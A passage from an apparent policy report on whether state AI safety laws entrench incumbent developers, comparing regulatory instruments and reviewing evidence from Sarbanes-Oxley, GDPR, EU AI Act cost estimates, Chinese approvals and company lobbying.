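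At the frontier, the cost of computing is usually a much bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Spending $5 million on compliance would take 12.5 percent of the invented laboratory's $40 million revenue, but it would equal only 0.3 percent of the $1.5 billion the laboratory spends on research each year. Investors who can pay for its chips can also pay for a risk officer. Revenue is therefore the wrong figure to use in the formula for such a company, and the percentages in the earlier example exaggerate the threat.

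### Comparing the instruments

| Effect on competition | Registration | Required structures | Safety-team quotas | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | A form and a share of the regulator's budget | Officers and auditors, who cost much the same at any size | Low for a percentage, higher for a minimum number of people | A long application and possibly months of delay |
| Incumbents' influence over standards | Very little, since the form asks for facts | Some, over which structures are good enough | Some, over what counts as safety work | Most, since the standard decides who may operate |
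| Demand for scarce specialists | Almost none | Auditors and risk staff | Safety researchers | Safety testers and lawyers |
| Duties passed on by contract | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, if the conditions cover suppliers |
| Possible help for a newcomer | Little | An audit report to show customers | Slower leaders, if the quota covers only them | Official approval |

Licensing is the rule most likely to entrench incumbents, mainly because of the delay. If an authority took six months to decide, the hypothetical laboratory would spend $750 million on research before it could launch anything, 150 times its $5 million compliance bill. Rivals that already had licences could keep selling while it waited. Legislators could not easily solve this by exempting small laboratories, because licences are meant to stop dangerous developers, some of which may have little revenue.

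Safety-team quotas probably come next. Under a quota set as a percentage of headcount, a company with a tenth of the staff would need a tenth of the researchers, but the quota would raise salaries even for exempt firms. It could also create a much larger cliff. If the laboratory passed the threshold and had to raise the safety share of its research budget from 5 to 10 percent, it would have to move $75 million into safety work. A quota on computing power would put less pressure on salaries, and one that covered only the leading developers might help their rivals catch up.

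If required structures applied to every developer, they would hurt smaller competitors more than a percentage quota would, because their cost is mostly fixed. With an exemption below $500 million, they should do little damage, as long as incumbents do not write the standards alone or force the same structures on their suppliers.

Registration is the organisational rule least likely to entrench incumbents. New York could still burden the smallest companies on its register unnecessarily if it split the regulator's costs equally. A share of $1.04 million would be about 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer just over the threshold and 0.0013 percent for the incumbent. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would remove that difference.

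A state that wanted licensing despite its effect on competition could set a deadline for each licensing decision and let applicants continue lower-risk work while they waited. It could also make existing developers apply at the same time as new ones, so that no developer got a licence just for being there first.

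## Evidence on whether regulation entrenches incumbents

The $5 million compliance cost in those examples was invented. Real figures for the state laws will take years to collect, but economists know a good deal about how older laws affected small companies. The closest precedent is an American law on company accounts.

### Internal controls at listed companies

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. The Act's most expensive part, Section 404, requires managers to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and an outside auditor to check those controls. Illinois will require something similar for AI developers' safety controls from 2028.

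The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to comply from late 2004 only if their public float was at least $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors and other insiders. The SEC extended the delay for smaller companies several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) separates the cost of the law from other changes affecting American companies at the time by comparing firms just above and just below the $75 million float at which it applied. A company with a float of $76 million is probably much like one with $74 million, so if its audit bill is far higher, the law is the likely reason. Iliev collected the floats of 301 firms by hand. Some had apparently pushed their float below $75 million on purpose, so he used each firm's float in 2002, before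 anyone had a reason to manipulate it, to predict which side of the threshold it would fall on in 2004.

Section 404 raised these firms' audit fees by 86 percent, according to the research review *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014). For an average firm, worth $135 million, the increase was about $528,000, or about 0.4 percent of its market value in a single year. Iliev also found that companies reported their earnings more cautiously, but that complying reduced the market value of small firms on balance.

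His estimate covers only small firms in the first year, when companies and auditors were still working out what to do. The largest 1,000 American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on Section 404 that year, and surveys found that costs fell by 15 to 40 percent in the second. Costs fell by roughly another quarter after regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007. Coates and Srinivasan add that some firms were paying for controls that older laws already required. But the extra cost persisted, and over 2004 to 2015 as a whole, firms near the threshold that had to comply paid about 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt ones.

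RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces government figures in which the median audit fee, as a percentage of revenue, was much higher for small companies than for large ones.

| Company's market value | 2003, before Section 404 | 2004, firms not filing a report on controls | 2004, firms filing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| $75 million to $250 million | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
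| $250 million to $500 million | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| $500 million to $700 million | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $700 million to $1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Section 404 seems to have raised costs by a similar proportion for small and large firms, though people often cite figures like these to show that it favoured big companies. The smallest firms already paid about nine times as large a share of revenue as the largest in 2003, and the ratio was also about nine among firms that filed reports in 2004. The gap did widen, from 0.57 to 1.01 percentage points, and that matters more to a small firm with thin profits. The comparison is rough because the firms that filed reports in 2004 were not the same group as the firms in the 2003 column.

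If an Illinois auditor charged $528,000, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay about 0.1 percent of it. A safety audit could easily cost more while auditors are scarce, but even ten times that price would be about 1 percent of revenue.

Scarce audit expertise hurt small companies under Section 404. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) describes a shortage in the first year, when small firms had to compete with large ones for auditors.

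The figures are also harder to apply to AI developers because Section 404 allows a company to leave a control broken as long as it discloses the problem. Of 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness in the three years to 2006, 59 percent had fixed it within a year, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness after three years. An AI developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law in all three states, so it can't save money by disclosing a failure and leaving it unfixed, though it can save money by promising less in the framework.

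### Companies that left the stock market

Critics of SOX argued that it would drive small companies off the stock market. Engel, Hayes and Wang, whose work Coates and Srinivasan review, found that the number of companies going private jumped in the 33 months after the act. The median company that went private was worth just $23 million.

It is hard to know what firms would have done without SOX. Kamar (2009), in *SOX and Going-Private Decisions*, summarises a study he wrote with Pinar Karaca-Mandic and Eric Talley that used foreign companies as a comparison group. They examined whether listed companies that were acquired went to private or listed buyers. If SOX was driving firms off public markets, private buyers should have become more common in America relative to elsewhere. This did not happen among companies in general, but it did among small American firms, mostly in the first year after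 the act.

Most of these firms were below the $75 million line, so they never had to pay for an auditor to check their controls. They may have left because they expected to have to pay. In 2003 the SEC had only given small companies more time to comply, and they did not get a permanent exemption until 2010. Other causes are also possible, since interest rates were low, private equity firms were buying heavily, and companies in Britain were going private at a similar pace. If the firms left because of what they expected to pay, legislators can avoid much of the damage by making an exemption permanent from the start, as the three AI laws do.

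A company can also "go dark", meaning it stops reporting to the SEC while its shares still trade. About 29 companies a year did this from 1998 to 2001, and about 123 a year from 2002 to 2004. *Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) attributes the increase largely to SOX. Many of the firms were in distress and wanted to save money, but others seem to have gone dark because the insiders who controlled them wanted to protect their privileges from scrutiny. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark.

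Some of these departures may have been a benefit of the law, since investors are probably safer when a badly run company leaves the market than when it stays with false accounts. This reasoning doesn't work for AI, because a developer that escapes the rules still has its model, and the people the model could harm never chose to invest in the developer.

Foreign companies also became less likely to list in the United States after 2002, and small, less profitable ones increasingly chose London. But the total value of new foreign listings rose, because larger companies from less developed countries came instead. Coates and Srinivasan report one explanation, that strict American rules were more valuable to companies from countries with weak rules. This resembles the argument that a good audit report could help an unknown AI developer win customers, although the companies that gained from the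 American rules were large.

The longest-running dispute is over firms that never went public. Cunningham (2025) pointed out to a House committee that the number of public companies had almost halved since SOX while the number of large private companies had grown sixfold, and named the auditor's check as one of the causes. The timing doesn't fit this argument well, since the number of small companies going public had already collapsed in 2001, a year before the act. That number did not recover after Congress exempted small firms.

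Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) estimated in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median American public company 4.1 percent of its market value. But when they modelled what would have happened without the rules, most of the decline in listings remained. A summary from Columbia Business School, where two of them work, attributes about 7.3 percent of the fall in new listings to regulation. Young companies stayed private mainly because private investors had become willing to give them very large sums.

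Private investors also fund most of the laboratories that might challenge the leading AI developers, so the finding that their money mattered more than compliance costs is reassuring. However, none of this research measures entrenchment directly, because a company that leaves the stock exchange can still sell its products and take customers from larger rivals. Researchers would have to track market shares to find out whether SOX protected incumbents.

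### Companies that stayed small to keep an exemption

Economists have also used the $75 million line to test whether companies hold back their growth to avoid a rule. Gao and colleagues compared exempt firms with slightly larger firms that were already over the line, before and after the SEC granted its first delay in 2003. The exempt firms invested less in buildings, equipment and acquisitions than the larger firms, paid out more cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Companies measured their float on one day a year, at the end of the second quarter. Exempt firms tended to publish more bad news and report lower earnings in that quarter, which would have pushed down their share price when float was measured.

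Companies had good reason to avoid crossing the threshold even once, because until December 2005 a firm that had crossed it could return to the lighter rules only if its float and revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years. The state AI laws make it easier to return, since a developer whose revenue falls back below $500 million can lose its heavier duties the following January.

Gao and colleagues show that some firms held back, but not how many. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, estimated the number using the float reported in companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms at each size, leaving out those near $75 million, and used it to estimate how many firms to expect just below that line. After SOX, there were 151 more annual reports in the $66 million to $75 million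 range than the 1,121 he expected.

That is an excess of 13 percent, or about a dozen companies a year nationwide. There was no excess before SOX. It almost disappeared after 2009, although the exemption had just become permanent and complying companies were still paying higher audit fees. Most of them seem to have decided that growing was worth the higher fees.

Dharmapala concludes that the results cast doubt on claims of a heavy burden, whereas Ewens and colleagues infer quite a large one from the same kind of evidence. They disagree about what it means when few companies cluster just below the threshold. A company may cross it because complying with the rules is cheap, or because staying below it (by buying back shares or borrowing more) is expensive. Dharmapala acknowledges that he cannot observe the cost of staying below. Ewens and colleagues estimate that cost, so their answer depends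 on the estimate being right. Ewens himself doubts that companies would manipulate their float indefinitely, because they want to grow and will eventually cross.

Most frontier developers would soon grow past $500 million anyway, so the SOX evidence suggests that the state laws' threshold would temporarily delay only a few slow-growing companies.

### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a less exact precedent because it mainly governs what companies do with personal data, although it also contains organisational rules, such as requiring some companies to appoint a data protection officer. It covers businesses of every size, with only minor relief for small ones, so it shows what might happen if a legislature dropped the revenue threshold.

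Most websites use other companies' technology to show advertisements, count visitors or connect to social media. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained the most share.

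The law did not favour Google or Facebook by name, but it plausibly led websites to keep well-known suppliers, because a website can itself be held responsible if it shares its visitors' data with a careless one. The study does not test website owners' reasons.

In an interview with the trade publication AdExchanger, *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition in the Short Term, Study Finds*, Garrett Johnson said that Google and Facebook had gained market share but, like everyone else, had lost business in absolute terms. Johnson and colleagues report that the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators were watching most closely. GDPR might therefore have entrenched incumbents in advertising, but an overall effect that faded within eight months did not entrench anyone.

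The results for mobile apps are worse. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, which the paper attributes to the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to a summary in NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, almost as much as the 47 percent fall in new apps overall. The fall in successful apps is the most important figure, because many apps have hardly any users and losing them would do the public little harm. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will do well, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also prevents many successful ones. Using a model of the app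 market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps fell by about a third in the long run, not counting what people gained in privacy.

A $20,000 compliance bill could end a student's app that took a month to write, but it would be negligible for a frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The finding is therefore more relevant to start-ups that build products on other companies' models than to frontier developers. These start-ups might face new duties through their contracts.

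Investors also became more cautious. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States around the time the law took effect. Relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. These are short-run effects, and investors may have paused until they understood the law and returned later. An American technology boom unrelated to privacy would also make Europe look worse in this comparison.

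### Studies of many industries at once

Researchers who study regulation in general need a way to measure it. One method is to count words such as "shall" and "must". The RegData database does this for American federal regulations and estimates which industries each passage concerns.

Two studies used the same database of federal regulations and reached opposite conclusions. *Regulating Away Competition* (James Bailey and Diana Thomas, 2017), which covers 1998 to 2011, found that industries with more rules had fewer new firms and slower job growth, and that small firms suffered more than large ones. *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok, 2018) found that the decades-long decline in new American companies was no worse in heavily regulated industries, and that federal regulation explained little or none of it.

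The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Bailey and Thomas found that 10 percent more regulation went with roughly half a percent fewer new firms. That effect could be real but far too small to explain a long national decline. Both papers also rely on the word count, which gives the same weight to a duty to file a form as to a duty to rebuild a factory. It also doesn't distinguish rules that exempt small firms from rules that don't, a distinction that AI legislators need to understand.

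In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used data on the jobs at individual workplaces, and on the tasks in each job, to estimate the share of companies' wage bills spent on complying with rules. It averaged 1.34 percent between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If compliance were mainly a fixed cost, the smallest workplaces should have spent the largest share.

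Exemptions could produce this pattern, because the smallest employers escape many rules and the largest can spread the cost. If so, mid-sized companies are worst off. The AI equivalent would be a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue. Trebbi and Zhang count only a company's own staff, though, so they miss fees paid to outside lawyers and auditors, on whom small firms tend to rely. They also cannot count companies that were never started because the rules deterred would-be founders.

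### Estimates of what AI rules cost

The best-known cost estimates for AI rules concern the EU AI Act, and most cover its rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment software. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, written for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021), estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These costs are nearly all fixed, so they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The higher set-up figure is 3.3 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of €10 million and 0.0033 percent for a firm with sales of €10 billion.

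The Center for Data Innovation used the same study to reach a much higher total. Its report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller, estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Several people connected with the original study objected that most AI systems would not count as high-risk and that many companies already did part of what the act required.

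Both sides had an interest in the answer. The Commission paid for the first study while preparing to propose the act. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Neither side could observe actual spending in 2021 or was estimating the cost of the duties that now apply to frontier models.

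A developer's costs under the EU's Code of Practice or the American state laws will depend largely on what it already does. A company that has published a safety framework since 2023 needs some legal work and a few more reports, while one with no safety staff needs to hire some, which will cost many times more. An accurate estimate would therefore give separate figures for the two and exclude work the company would have done without the law.

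Much of the argument about start-ups relies on hypothetical cases. Eden warned that New York's clause on distilled models would make a start-up with $30 million in capital run a safety programme designed for a very large company, but such a start-up would fall far below the revenue threshold he reported.

### New entrants under Chinese rules

China is the best place to study how a strict scheme affects AI companies, because officials there examine generative AI services before public release. If prior approval always protected incumbents, the early approvals should have gone to the technology giants.

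China's approvals for public chatbots went to both established companies and start-ups. The first group to open their chatbots to the public, at the end of August 2023, included the search company Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was only a few months old. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology companies, launched theirs in September. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them in that year.

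These numbers show that a new company can get through the process quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about entry overall. The regulator counts services, and a large company may have several. The regulator also does not publish a list of applicants that failed or gave up. Chinese start-ups had help unrelated to the filing rules as well, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and local governments have subsidised AI companies. It is therefore unclear how many services there would have been without the approval system.

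The American laws will be even harder to study, because there are so few leading companies and less than a year of data from one state. A single large funding round could hide any effect on the entry of new companies. Investment figures for 2026 also reflect that year's pauses, break-ins and stock market listings, and nobody could separate the effects of those events from the effect of California's act.

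### What companies lobbied for

With so little data, people often infer who gains from a law from who supported it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. OpenAI did not endorse it and had asked Governor Newsom to let developers comply by following European or federal arrangements instead. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill. After Newsom signed it, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz praised its allowances for start-ups but warned that rules on how developers build AI could drive out small companies and entrench the largest.

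OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of New York's RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, while asking for a federal law. But a political fund called Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, the assembly member who had sponsored the act. The fund's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. It had published a safety framework two years before the law, so complying would be cheaper for it than for a developer without one. Its support also fits its stated reason, that it wants competitors to take the precautions it already takes. A law that makes careless companies spend more on safety will raise rivals' costs even if nobody intended to gain from it.

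The rivals that would pay more are also mostly very large companies, such as Meta and xAI, and the most important duties do not apply to developers with little revenue. If Anthropic had wanted to shut out newcomers, it might have asked for a lower threshold.

Opposition from investors is no better evidence that a law hurts start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many small companies, but also in xAI, which was large enough for the laws to affect it directly. A company may also oppose a bill just because it fears the next one will be stricter.

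Companies' behaviour is slightly more informative when it places a burden on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the much smaller French developer Mistral all signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while Meta refused. Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, so Mistral evidently disliked the rules but could accept them. This is weak evidence, however, because Mistral is only one company of its size and had to comply with the act whether or not it signed.

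### Laws with and without exemptions

The most worrying results come from the GDPR, which gives small companies almost no exemption. Apps disappeared, venture deals fell and concentration rose temporarily under a law that applied to the newest and smallest firms from its first day. Similar effects might follow if a state applied its full AI rules to every developer, but these results are a poor guide to the three state laws, which exempt smaller developers from their main duties. Like the GDPR, China's filing rules have no exemption based on revenue, and the European cost estimates mostly assume a company that has to comply in full.

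Iliev's estimate comes from a law with an exemption, but it measures the cost to companies just above the exemption threshold. It is therefore somewhat informative about a developer with $501 million in revenue, but not about a laboratory with $40 million. The evidence on firms that limited their growth to stay exempt applies best to AI regulation, because it concerns the exemption itself.

Exempting small firms would not prevent every effect found under the GDPR. Websites may have dropped small suppliers because the websites themselves had legal duties. If so, exempting the suppliers would not have helped them keep those customers. A hospital or bank that is legally responsible for the AI it uses could avoid exempt developers for the same reason.
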